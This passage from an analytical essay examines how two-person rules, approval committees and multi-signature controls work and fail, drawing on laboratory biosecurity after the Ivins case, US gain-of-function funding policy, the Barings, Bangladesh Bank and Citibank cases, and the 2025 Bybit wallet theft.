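| One works, one watches | Only observes | Costs the most, and a wrong act may look like a normal one |
| Nobody is in the laboratory alone | Does their own work nearby | A busy colleague can easily miss a small theft |
| One works, one assists | Helps with difficult procedures | Many experiments do not need a helper |
| One inside, one outside | Keeps in touch by camera or scheduled calls | Has to get in, or send for help, before anyone can step in |
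| Video | Watches live or reviews recordings | Live watching is expensive and takes training |

Where a risk assessment called for it, the committee backed having one person inside and another in direct contact with them who could arrange a rescue. It regarded this as a safety measure with only indirect security benefits. To prevent theft, it preferred to control and record who enters.

A camera can detect a theft and may deter one, but it cannot intervene. A colleague in the room can object, get in the way or press a panic button, but she might not. LeDuc and colleagues described people with independent access as "generally well respected and trusted by their colleagues". That trust is a good reason to let them work alone, but it would also make a colleague hesitate to challenge them. To someone watching, Ivins taking a tube of anthrax from a freezer would have looked like a senior anthrax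 researcher's routine work.

A second person in the laboratory might not notice a theft. Bacteria multiply, so a thief needs only an invisible trace from one vial to grow a large culture within hours or a day. Taking that trace leaves the number of vials unchanged, so the National Research Council thought that counting them gives a false sense of security. A partner in a nuclear no-lone zone must be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and few laboratory observers could do that reliably.

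Under a strict two-person rule, the observer could stop the work by walking out, as long as somebody enforced the rule after she left. But the scientist could ask another colleague to sit in, so her refusal would be a veto only if nobody else could take her place.

Cameras have an advantage in a laboratory that they would lack in a missile silo, because a stolen microbe does no harm until the thief uses it, which may take days or weeks. If someone checks the night's recordings the next morning, the laboratory may still have time to act, whereas recordings left unchecked until people fall ill help only the investigators.

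### Screening and reporting

Many proposals after the Ivins case aimed to identify dangerous insiders before they acted. The National Research Council was sceptical that screening could do this. The FBI's checks had led to 192 rejections in 31,349 applications, and 22 of those rejections were overturned on appeal. Such a low rate might mean that the checks were too lenient, or that institutions had already turned away unsuitable people. The committee could not tell which without knowing how many applicants were dangerous.

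Real threats are so rare that they are hard to screen for. The committee borrowed an example from an earlier study of lie detectors, in which 10,000 employees include 10 spies. A fairly accurate test set to catch eight of the spies would also accuse 1,598 loyal employees. If examiners set it to accuse only about 40 loyal employees, it would miss eight spies.

The committee put more hope in colleagues. Research on insider crimes suggests that most people who commit them give signs beforehand, which untrained colleagues tend to miss. The committee therefore recommended training, ways to report worries about oneself or others, and support for people in difficulty. Reporting a concern cannot stop that night's experiment, but it may prompt managers to suspend someone's access, which stops all of that person's work with the agent.

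Since 2012 the government has applied stricter rules to "Tier 1" agents, the ones it considers best suited to causing mass casualties or severe economic damage. Institutions must keep assessing the suitability of everyone with access to them. *Personnel Reliability*, a guidance page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, says such measures can reduce but not eliminate the risk from insiders.

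The select agent regulations never adopted a general two-person rule. For Tier 1 agents, they address solitary night work like Ivins's by requiring specific approval from the institution's "responsible official", or a deputy, to enter outside normal hours. That official can therefore refuse before anyone is alone with the agent. The official must also tell CDC within 24 hours if an agent goes missing, so the system depends on an employee being willing to report their own employer.

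### Freezers and doors

A freezer lock stops anyone whose card is not on its access list. Tier 1 agents must be kept behind at least three barriers, and a freezer lock can be one of them. None of these barriers would have stopped Ivins, because he was on the access list.

Whoever manages the access list can override the lock by adding a name. This leaves a record if the system logs changes to the list as well as door openings, and if the person who edits the list cannot edit the log. Otherwise, one administrator could add a name, let someone in and remove the name without leaving a record of the changes.

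If a freezer opened only with two people's cards, the second person could block access by withholding hers. She would need to be present only for the few minutes it takes to remove the stock, not for the whole experiment. This would avoid most of the directors' objections, but it would not protect microbes already in use. The National Research Council wanted laboratories to track access to those too, in dishes, tubes or animals.

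The entrance to a level 4 laboratory usually has two doors in a row, with an interlock that keeps one shut while the other is open, so that contaminated air has no clear way out. The interlock applies to everyone, including the laboratory's director. But such doors normally have an emergency release that one person can operate, so that people can escape a fire or reach an injured colleague.

The release is a proper emergency override if it sets off an alarm outside, but it becomes a quiet override if staff have silenced the alarm because it kept going off. A maintenance engineer who can disable the interlock could also create a quiet override without touching the release.

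### Biosafety committees

An institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, must have an institutional biosafety committee if it works with genetically modified material. The committee can refuse to let an experiment begin. At Boston University it decides by a majority of the members present, so no single member has a veto. If seven attend, four votes are needed to approve or block an experiment. If only five attend, three can approve it.

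Officials can change who votes. At Virginia Tech, the vice president for research appoints the committee's members and chair. A vice president who disliked a refusal could wait for a member's term to end and appoint someone more agreeable. Institutions must report committee changes to NIH each year, so there would be a record of the replacement, but the roster would not show the reason for it.

Ignoring the committee is riskier. An institution that let an experiment start without the required approval would break the conditions of its NIH funding. It would also have to report any significant violation within 30 days, though the weakness of this requirement is that the institution reports on itself.

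Some experiments need more than the committee's approval. Middle Tennessee State University (2026) lists one such category under the current NIH guidelines, making genes for toxins that kill at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. Both NIH and the committee must approve this work, so either can stop it. The select agent regulations separately require approval from CDC or the Department of Agriculture for "restricted experiments", such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. CDC acts under the health secretary's authority, so the secretary could reverse a refusal by its staff. The request for approval must be in writing, so there would be a record, though not necessarily a public one.

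In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing its guidelines. *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to natural microbes that cause human disease and require each committee to have at least two members from outside the institution. An institution would have to alert NIH within about 24 hours of discovering work that lacked the committee's approval. It would also have to publish its incident reports, which outsiders now have to request under the Freedom of Information Act.

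Other parts of the draft would make approval easier. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that committees may not delegate their decisions today, but under the draft, one member could approve some lower-risk work, including experiments with natural microbes that rarely cause serious disease. That member could refer a difficult case to the full committee, but colleagues who would have objected might learn of an approval only after it was given. Today NIH must agree before a laboratory moves any project to a lower level of containment. Under the draft, the committee could approve the move alone for less dangerous microbes, and for more dangerous ones once NIH had approved them for lower containment.

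Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

### Federal funding since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for research that might turn out to be "dangerous gain-of-function" work. Broadly, such work makes a microbe or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, in ways that could seriously damage society. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency issued that May and June to carry out the order.

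The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, made the ban on dangerous work permanent and replaced a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research. It left the select agent regulations unchanged. Research that only might be dangerous can receive federal money again, but only after a review:

1. The lead scientist decides whether a proposal falls under the policy and signs a statement saying so.
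2. The institution certifies the statement, and the funding agency checks it.
3. If the proposal might be dangerous, the scientist and a review group at the institution write a risk assessment and a plan for preventing dangerous work.
4. A single national panel, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, has about 90 days to make a recommendation.
5. The funding agency decides.

The panel therefore has no veto. An agency could fund a project against the panel's advice if the agency itself judged that the work was not banned. Each year, the panel must publish its recommendations without sensitive details, and agencies must report to three senior White House officials. A careful outsider might notice the disagreement by comparing the recommendations with the grants, but perhaps only after the experiment had finished.

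The panel is easiest to evade at the start. If a scientist wrongly states that a proposal is harmless, the panel will probably never review it unless the institution or the agency notices. Both rely largely on the scientist's own description, so a misleading proposal could deceive them both. The panel may audit up to 25% of these statements each year, so a false one would have at least a three in four chance of escaping the audit. A scientist who is caught can lose federal funding for up to five years.

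In a public health emergency, or for work critical to national security, an agency head who has consulted two White House officials can ask the panel to finish its review within 30 days. This is better than most emergency overrides because it shortens the review without skipping it.

Microbiologists have objected to the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which warned that the categories are so broad that stopping the research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The definition can cover making a microbe resistant to a vaccine if the result could seriously damage society, but researchers may want to study such resistance to design a better vaccine.

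Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review groups. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review process are in place, so a delay keeps the research on hold.

All these refusals concern federal money. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the policy does not forbid the work. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. A scientist whose proposal the government rejects could therefore look for a private sponsor. The government acknowledges in the policy that closing this gap will take new legislation.

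## Banks: Barings in 1995, Bangladesh Bank in 2016 and Citibank in 2020

An agency that funds risky research relies largely on the scientist's own description of it. Banks can more easily catch a false report, because almost every payment or trade leaves a second record at another institution. That record helps only if someone independent reads it before the money is beyond recovery.

### How a bank divides a payment or a trade

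Suppose a company asks its bank to pay a supplier $50,000. One employee, the maker, enters the amount and the supplier's account number into the payment system, which holds the payment until a second employee, the checker, approves it. The bank then settles the payment, meaning that the money moves, often through a correspondent bank, another bank that holds an account for it. Afterwards, in a step called reconciliation, someone who neither entered nor approved the payment compares the bank's books with the correspondent's statement.

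Trading firms divide the work in a similar way. Traders in the front office make the deals, and staff in the back office confirm each deal with the other side, pay or collect the money, and reconcile the records.

If any member of a team can act as checker, no single checker has a veto, because the maker can enter a rejected payment again and another checker may approve it. The person who reconciles the accounts can't veto the payment either, because the money has already gone. But she works from a statement written outside the bank, so she can catch a mistake that both the maker and the checker made.

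### What supervisors ask for

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards. Its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) drew on the bank losses of the preceding years. The sixth of the framework's 13 principles is that banks should not give staff conflicting responsibilities. They should identify potential conflicts, keep them small and have someone independent monitor them.

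Under other principles, internal auditors should be independent of the business they examine and report directly to the board or its audit committee, and managers should promptly fix any weaknesses found. The framework does not set the number of approvers or specify what a checker must look at.

The committee still lists the framework as current. Its standard on internal control, in force since April 2024 and reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024), cites the 1998 document. Under the standard, supervisors should make sure that banks maintain an "effectively controlled and tested operating environment". Under European guidelines, which appear in Better Regulation's *Internal control framework* (2022), supervisors should assess whether a bank separates duties adequately. Testing is important because a supervisor can learn from an organisation chart that two people hold two jobs,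 but not whether one of them does both.

### Barings

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. In 1992 Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of its futures company in Singapore. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal at a later date. Barings allowed Leeson to carry out clients' orders and to do what it called switching, which meant buying a contract on one exchange and selling its equivalent on another when the two prices briefly differed. Switching carries little risk, because a gain on one contract offsets a loss on the other. Leeson instead bet on the direction of Japanese share prices and interest rates, and lost money almost from the start.

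Leeson could hide the losses because he also ran the back office, so the clerks who settled his trades worked for him. Banks use an error account to hold trades that staff cannot yet match. Leeson opened one in July 1992, numbered 88888, and put his losses in it. He then asked a systems consultant to remove the account from the daily reports that the Singapore office sent to London.

*Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the official British inquiry, explains how Leeson made switching look profitable. On the exchange floor, he traded contracts between account 88888 and one of the switching accounts at the market price, then had the clerks record different prices in Barings' books. On 23 January 1995, for instance, he traded 3,000 contracts at 17,810, but the clerks recorded the price as 18,815. This gave the switching account about ¥1.5 billion of false profit and added the same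 amount to the losses in account 88888. A back office that did not answer to Leeson could have found the difference by comparing the books with the exchange's price.

The inquiry, published as the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), reconstructed his results.

| Period | Profit reported | Actual loss | Cumulative loss at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
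| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Closing the remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The whole group had capital of about £350 million at the end of 1994.

In August 1994, internal auditors had called Leeson's two roles "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and with the bank. Simon Jones, the chief operating officer of Barings Securities in Singapore, told them that Leeson would give up all these duties immediately. Leeson kept them all, and no senior manager in London checked whether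 he had given them up.

There were several reasons for this, and most of them were ordinary:

- **Money.** Managers thought Leeson was producing almost half the firm's profits. The auditors themselves worried about a competitor hiring him, as The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* reported after the audit leaked.
- **Staffing.** The auditors accepted that Leeson would have to remain active in the back office because it lacked experienced senior people. Managers replied to a proposal for a separate risk manager by saying there was not enough work for a full-time post.
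- **Unclear responsibility.** Leeson reported to different managers for different purposes. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, said that no one at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994.

The auditors could only make recommendations, but the staff in London who sent Leeson money could have refused to send it. He needed a great deal because an exchange requires traders to deposit cash, called margin, and asks for more as their positions lose value. London supplied the cash without independently checking the requests. Managers generally believed they were lending it to clients, but did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral. Anyone who had insisted on a list of those clients before sending the next payment would probably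 have exposed the fraud.

Barings in London also received a margin file from Singapore that still included account 88888, but nobody analysed it. On 11 January 1995 an official of the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a $100 million margin shortfall in that account. According to The Independent, he complained that he could not get an adequate explanation simply because Leeson was away. The official had noticed the problem from outside the firm, but Leeson controlled the answers Barings gave him.

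Barings still had time to act on that letter. An inquiry report quoted by The Independent found that the bank could probably have survived if it had acted at any point before February, since at the end of January it had incurred only a quarter of its eventual losses. Administrators took over on 26 February. The Dutch bank ING bought the business, and a Singapore court later sent Leeson to prison.

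A settlement clerk, a reconciliation, a finance department and auditors in two countries were all supposed to stop a false trade at Barings, but Leeson could override these checks by himself as long as London kept sending money. The outside auditors in Singapore nevertheless judged the company's controls satisfactory.

### Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps most of its foreign reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On Thursday 4 February 2016, after Bangladesh Bank's staff had gone home for the weekend, intruders inside its computer systems began ordering payments from that account through SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. The FBI attributes the attack to hackers working for North Korea.

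The New York Fed paid five of the 35 orders.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Fed did not pay | 30 | $850 million |
| Paid, then returned from Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million |
| Paid to accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |
| Total | 35 | $951 million |

A bank can set up its SWIFT software so that one employee enters a payment and others verify and release it. But the software identifies people by credentials such as passwords, so an intruder who holds several employees' credentials can carry out all their steps alone. The New York Fed could not tell an intruder from Bangladesh Bank's employees either. It later said that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders (Fortune, 2016). Authentication showed that the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's system, but not that anyone at the bank had decided to send them.

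Bangladesh Bank's employees had no chance to refuse, and the intruders tried to keep them from finding out in time. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), which opened a lawsuit in New York, describes how the intruders erased files and records to hide what they had done. They also chose their dates so that, for four days, offices would be closed in at least one of Bangladesh, New York and the Philippines. The weekend is Friday and Saturday in Bangladesh and Saturday and Sunday in New York, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines.

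### How the other banks stopped most of the money

The people who stopped the money worked at banks whose systems the intruders did not control. The New York Fed at first rejected the orders because they lacked details about the receiving banks, but the intruders corrected them and tried again. Reuters reported in July 2016 that staff then examined the orders more closely because the Philippine branch due to receive the money was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" happened to be the name of a company under American sanctions. They held back the remaining 30 orders.

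The $20 million went to Sri Lanka, for a supposed charity. The receiving bank thought the sum unusually large and queried Deutsche Bank, which had routed the payment. Staff there noticed that "foundation" was misspelled and asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Both banks could see that the payment was odd without knowing about the intrusion.

Counting the Sri Lankan payment, outsiders saved about 91% of the money. That is a good result for checks outside the compromised system, but it owed a lot to luck. If the branch had been on another street, the New York Fed might well have paid more of the orders. Bangladesh Bank's officials thought it should have paid none, and an internal document called the five payments a "major lapse". The New York Fed maintained that it had followed the standard procedure, which is what worried other central banks. In 2018 a committee of central banks that sets standards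 for payment systems published a strategy on this kind of fraud. The committee asked the operators and users of payment networks to improve how they detect suspicious payments, as well as how they secure their own computers.

The $81 million went to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a large Philippine bank. By Bangladesh Bank's account, RCBC had a control that should have exposed them months before the theft. Someone had opened five accounts in May 2015 in the names of people who did not exist, with $500 in each. RCBC sends every new customer a thank-you letter, and four of the five letters came back undelivered between June and August. RCBC's rules then required the branch to explain in a weekly report what it had done about the returned letters. RCBC notified the branch manager, her supervisor and a customer relations officer at the branch, but nobody wrote the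 report.

If this is right, RCBC made the same mistake as Barings by relying on the people under suspicion to act on the warning. The letters were a cheap and fairly independent check, although one that came back was for an account that never received stolen money. If RCBC had frozen every account whose letter was returned until someone at head office had spoken to the customer, the thieves could have used only one of the four accounts that received the $81 million. About $22.7 million left one account on the day it arrived, and nearly all the rest had gone by 9 February. Much of the money went to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover.

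RCBC denies that it owes Bangladesh Bank the money. A Philippine court convicted the branch manager of money laundering in 2019. According to Fortune (2016), a Bangladeshi investigator told reporters that some mid-ranking officials at Bangladesh Bank also had links to the hackers. If so, the intruders had inside help as well as stolen credentials, but Bangladesh Bank alleges no inside help in its lawsuit's account of the intrusion.

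Bangladesh Bank had recovered only about $15 million of the $81 million by the end of 2016. In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). Bangladesh Bank's case in New York's state court was still going in April 2026, when Judge Andrea Masley ruled in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) on which documents to keep secret.

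### Citibank

Citibank handled the payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting money from Revlon and passing it to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it intended to pay them $7.8 million in interest, but by mistake it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, which paid off the whole outstanding loan three years early. The mistake involved neither dishonest staff nor a break-in to the bank's systems.

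Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one that day. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay the interest due and leave the rest of the loan in place. Staff therefore entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, with the principal (the sum originally borrowed) to go to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank. Three people then approved the payment, according to Judge Jesse Furman's trial court opinion of February 2021.

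1. The maker worked in India for Wipro, an outsourcing company. To divert the principal, he had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". He filled in only the first.
2. The checker, a colleague at Wipro, reviewed the entry and also believed that the first field was enough. He emailed the third person for approval, noting that the principal was set to go to the wash account.
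3. The approver, a Citibank manager in Delaware, shared the same belief. He replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to wash.

Citibank called this a "six-eye" procedure. Its manual required all three fields to be filled in, so any of the three men could have caught the error by looking up the instructions. None had a reason to, because what he saw matched what he expected. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but without the amount, and some money was supposed to leave.

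The third approval added very little protection because all three checks relied on the same false belief about the software, which made this a common cause failure. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved too.

Citibank was about to send out more than a hundred times the interest it owed the lenders. Someone who knew nothing about wash accounts might have refused the payment if they had seen the total leaving the bank beside the $7.8 million it meant to pay. A program could make the same comparison and hold any payment that failed it.

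Citibank found the error the next day and asked for its money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to Midpage (2022), but others kept roughly $500 million. They relied on a rule that a creditor may keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if it did not know about the mistake. Furman agreed, because the sums matched Revlon's debt to the cent and he thought it would have been close to irrational to assume that a bank like Citibank had made such an enormous error.

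An appeal court overturned the decision in September 2022. It held that the lenders were not yet entitled to the money, because the loan was not due until 2023. It also held that they should have asked questions, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and nobody had given the usual notice of early repayment. If the first decision had stood, the mistake would have cost Citibank about $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

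The courts remedied Citibank's loss two years later. They could do so because the recipients were identifiable investment firms with money and lawyers, unlike the casino gamblers in Manila in the Bangladesh Bank theft.

### Why checkers defer

In a 2014 article on what he called the principle of duality in the segregation of duties, the Swedish sociologist Oskar Engdahl discussed using paired controls to make banks follow the rules. A bank can easily have two people take part in a transaction, but getting each of them to judge it separately is harder. Most of the experimental evidence on why comes from outside banking.

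One reason is that people make less effort when they share a task. In 1979 the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Students who wrongly believed that one other person was shouting with them made 82% as much noise as they did alone. When they believed five others were shouting, the figure fell to 74%. The percentages do not carry over to reviewing loan payments, which is a very different task, but a checker who knows that two colleagues will also look has the same excuse to make less effort.

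In a 2000 study closer to the Citibank case, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews on a task where an automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss the problem or follow the wrong instruction. Training people about this tendency made them follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice problems the aid had not reported. Citibank's three approvers likewise relied on one program, and nothing on the screen plainly showed that $894 million was about to leave the bank.

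Seniority also matters, although perhaps less than one famous experiment suggests. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of the 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test, but with a drug the nurses knew and a chance to talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 complied. A junior checker is therefore more likely to refuse if she understands the transaction and can ask someone other than the person who wants it approved.

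Finally, the checker may benefit from approving. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people roll dice in private and report the results one after the other, and paid both if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would have matched about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported matches 82% of the time. At Barings, the draft accounts for 1994 set aside £102 million for a bonus pool, so managers who asked hard questions about Leeson's profits would have been questioning their own pay. Even if they didn't know about the fraud, they had little reason to look for it.

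Each explanation has a different remedy. A checker who tries less hard because others will also check needs sole responsibility for some part of the work. A checker who trusts the screen needs information from another source, and a checker whose bonus depends on the trade should not check it.

### The errors that never become news

Defenders of maker and checker controls can fairly object that three disasters are a poor sample, because a payment that a checker sends back for correction never reaches a court or a newspaper. If a bank's makers got 1,000 payments wrong in a month and its checkers caught 950, the public might hear about one of the other 50 and conclude that checking does not work.

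Banks rarely publish the number of payments they reject, so it is hard to say how many errors their checkers catch. The best evidence on checking itself comes from data entry. Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to type in data once, to type it in and check it by eye, or to type it in twice so that a computer could flag any differences. The students who checked by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who entered everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked.

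This supports the defenders only if the checker types the amount and account number again from the customer's original instruction, without seeing the maker's entry. That should catch most typing errors, whereas a checker who looks over a completed screen may catch few. Re-entry would not have helped at Citibank, where the checker would have filled in the same single field as the maker. It also would not have stopped the intruders at Bangladesh Bank, who could have typed everything twice.

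In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. The employee who handled the payment and the official who checked it both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances and caught the error an hour and a half after it appeared in the accounts. Citigroup reversed the credit before any money left the bank. According to an internal report, the bank had ten such near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before.

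These near misses are errors that got past the first checks and were caught by a later one, so a count of them leaves out the errors that the first checks stopped. They show that a large bank can make enormous mistakes about once a month without losing the money. In the $81 trillion case, two people reviewed the payment and approved it before someone caught the error by looking at the bank's balances.

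## Bybit in 2025: several signatures on a transaction the signers could not read

When a bank requires two people to approve a payment, an administrator can often waive the rule, because staff and software apply it. Some cryptocurrency wallets prevent this by enforcing the same kind of rule with mathematics. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from one such wallet at Bybit, with every required approval in place.

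### How a multi-signature wallet works

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. People move money on it by signing transactions with private keys, which are long secret numbers. Anyone can check a signature without learning the key. An ordinary wallet has one key, so anyone who steals that key can take everything in the wallet.

A multi-signature wallet is a program on the blockchain that holds funds and releases them only when k of n private keys have signed the same transaction. With a quorum of 3 of 6, it works like this:

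1. Someone proposes a transaction, such as sending 100 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to a certain address.
2. Software condenses the details into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one digit of the amount produces a completely different fingerprint.
3. Three of the six signers each use a device that holds their key to sign the fingerprint.
4. The wallet program works out the fingerprint again from the transaction it has received, checks the three signatures against it, and carries out the transaction.

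A thief cannot forge a signature or move it to another transaction, and the company that wrote the program cannot lower the quorum. But in a wallet made by Safe, the provider Bybit used, any group of signers large enough to send money can also add signers, change the quorum or replace the wallet's program. The awkward answer to Saltzer and Schroeder's question about who can change the access list is therefore the same group that can spend the money.

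### The theft

Bybit is a Dubai-based exchange where customers trade and store cryptocurrency. It kept much of its ether in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline, and moved some to a more accessible "warm" wallet when it needed to. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the transfer planned for 21 February as routine. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. In a livestream two hours after the theft, he said that all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

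The signers had in fact signed an instruction to replace the wallet's program with one that the thieves controlled. It carried valid signatures from three of the six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), and the thieves emptied the wallet within 13 blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so this took less than three minutes. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) counts 401,347 ether among the stolen funds. Zhou later told the New York Times that about half an hour after he signed, his finance chief phoned him with the news.

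At first nobody knew why the screens had been wrong, and two early assessments turned out to be mistaken. The security company Trail of Bits thought the attackers had broken into several signers' devices (*The $1.5B Bybit Hack*, 2025). Safe wrote that it was confident there was no exploit in its official website, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*.

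Forensic investigators found that all the computers used for signing had stored the same code from Safe's website, which someone had altered on 19 February, two days before the theft. The altered code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and from one other address, which the investigators suspected belonged to the thieves, according to cryptonewz's *Bybit Releases Forensic Report Linking $1.5B Hack to Safe Wallet Compromise*. Safe's wallets held more than $100 billion in assets, according to Blockworks, but its other customers saw nothing unusual and so could not raise the alarm. Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, found that clean code was back on the site two minutes after the theft.

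The Safe Ecosystem Foundation announced that Safe's own inquiry had traced the attack to the computer of one of its developers. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*.

| Act | Who it took |
|---|---|
| Send money from the wallet | 3 of the 6 signers |
| Replace the wallet's program | 3 of the 6 signers |
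| Block either of these by refusing | 4 of the 6 signers |
| Change what every signer saw | Apparently, the access of one developer at Safe |

The thieves needed to break into only one device, which belonged to a company other than Bybit. Trail of Bits had first guessed at an attack that would have required breaking into at least three.

Little of the money came back, and in April 2025 Zhou reported that less than 4% of the stolen funds had been frozen. Unlike the payments in the Bangladesh Bank theft, a blockchain transfer does not pass through an outside bank that can hold it. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* points out that cryptocurrency also has no equivalent of American deposit insurance. Bybit's customers kept their money because the company could borrow enough to cover the loss.

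### What the signatures proved

The thieves did not exploit any flaw in the wallet's program, according to Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident*. The program counted three genuine signatures on one transaction, as promised. Those signatures proved that three people had approved the transaction, but not that they knew what it would do. Like Citibank's three approvers, they all had the same false belief about what they were approving, but at Bybit someone had deliberately misled them.

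Requiring all six signatures would not have helped Bybit, because the other three signers would have opened the same website and seen the same address.

This had already happened twice. In July 2024 the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million from a wallet that normally required three signatures from its own staff and a final one from Liminal, an outside company. WazirX blamed a mismatch between what Liminal's website displayed and what the signers signed, while Liminal denied that anyone had breached its systems. That October the lending service Radiant Capital lost about $50 million after attackers infected the computers of at least three developers. Radiant's signers had simulated the transactions shown on their screens, and the results looked normal, but their devices were signing different transactions.

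The Bybit theft did not much surprise specialists. Two weeks earlier, when asked whether 2025 would bring a billion-dollar theft, Josselin Feist of Trail of Bits replied that if it did, the cause would be "an operational security issue" and not a fault in a blockchain program.

The signers' carelessness may have played a part, but Bybit had not given them a practical way to use the screens on their signing devices. Safe's website could not alter those screens, and Blockworks advised people in the signers' position to check the raw transaction data as well as the website. But the screens mostly showed code and fingerprints, which mean nothing to most people. A signer who refused everything he could not read would have had to refuse Bybit's ordinary transfers too.

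An approver can vouch only for what they can verify independently of whoever requests the approval. At Bybit, the same website prepared the transaction and displayed its details to the signers, so whoever controlled the website could show them one transaction while having them sign another.

### Making the transaction readable

The most direct remedy is a signing device that translates the transaction into words. Bybit's signers might then have read "replace this wallet's program" on the device while the website showed a transfer. In October 2025 Ledger, a large maker of signing devices, launched a service that does this for Safe's wallets. At launch it charged $10 for most transactions and 0.05% of the amount for token transfers, or $50,000 on a transfer of $100 million.

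A device can translate a transaction only if someone has already described the blockchain program involved. There are millions of these programs, and people have to write and update the descriptions, so a signer still sees code when a program has none. The devices can also share a fault. A flaw in some of the software on Coldcard, another signing device, let thieves work out users' keys and steal up to $130 million, according to The Block's *MPC Wallet*. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving its signers devices from different makers, but it then has to maintain several systems and train people to use them.

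Signers can also recompute the fingerprint themselves by typing the details from the website into separate software on another computer, then compare the result with the fingerprint on the signing device. At Bybit the two fingerprints would have differed, because the website described a transfer and the device was about to sign something else.

Free tools calculate the fingerprint, and Safe now displays it to make comparison easier. Checking takes each signer a few minutes of tedious work per transaction. The signer, or a program, has to compare all 64 characters. People will be tempted to compare only the first and last four, but those eight characters have just 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an attacker's computer to search for a harmful transaction that matches. The second computer must also get its software from somewhere other than the website it is checking.

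Recomputing the fingerprint shows only that the device is signing the transaction displayed on the website. If that transaction sends money to the wrong address, the fingerprints will still match. The signer has to get the right address from someone else, for example by phoning the colleague who asked for the transfer.

### Delays that any signer can use to cancel

A delay gives signers time to find out what they have signed. The wallet accepts a fully signed transaction but waits, say, 24 hours before carrying it out, and any one signer can cancel it in the meantime. Bybit's quorum let three signers start a transaction but required four to stop it. With a cancellable delay, one signer could stop it, which makes the delay an asymmetric veto.

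Lending and trading programs on Ethereum often delay changes to their rules. Compound, one of the older lending programs, waits two days after its users vote for a change before applying it. A day's wait on every transfer would be hard for an exchange, whose customers expect quick withdrawals, but Bybit could have delayed only changes to the wallet's program, which it seldom needed to make. The main drawback would have been a slower repair if someone found a dangerous bug.

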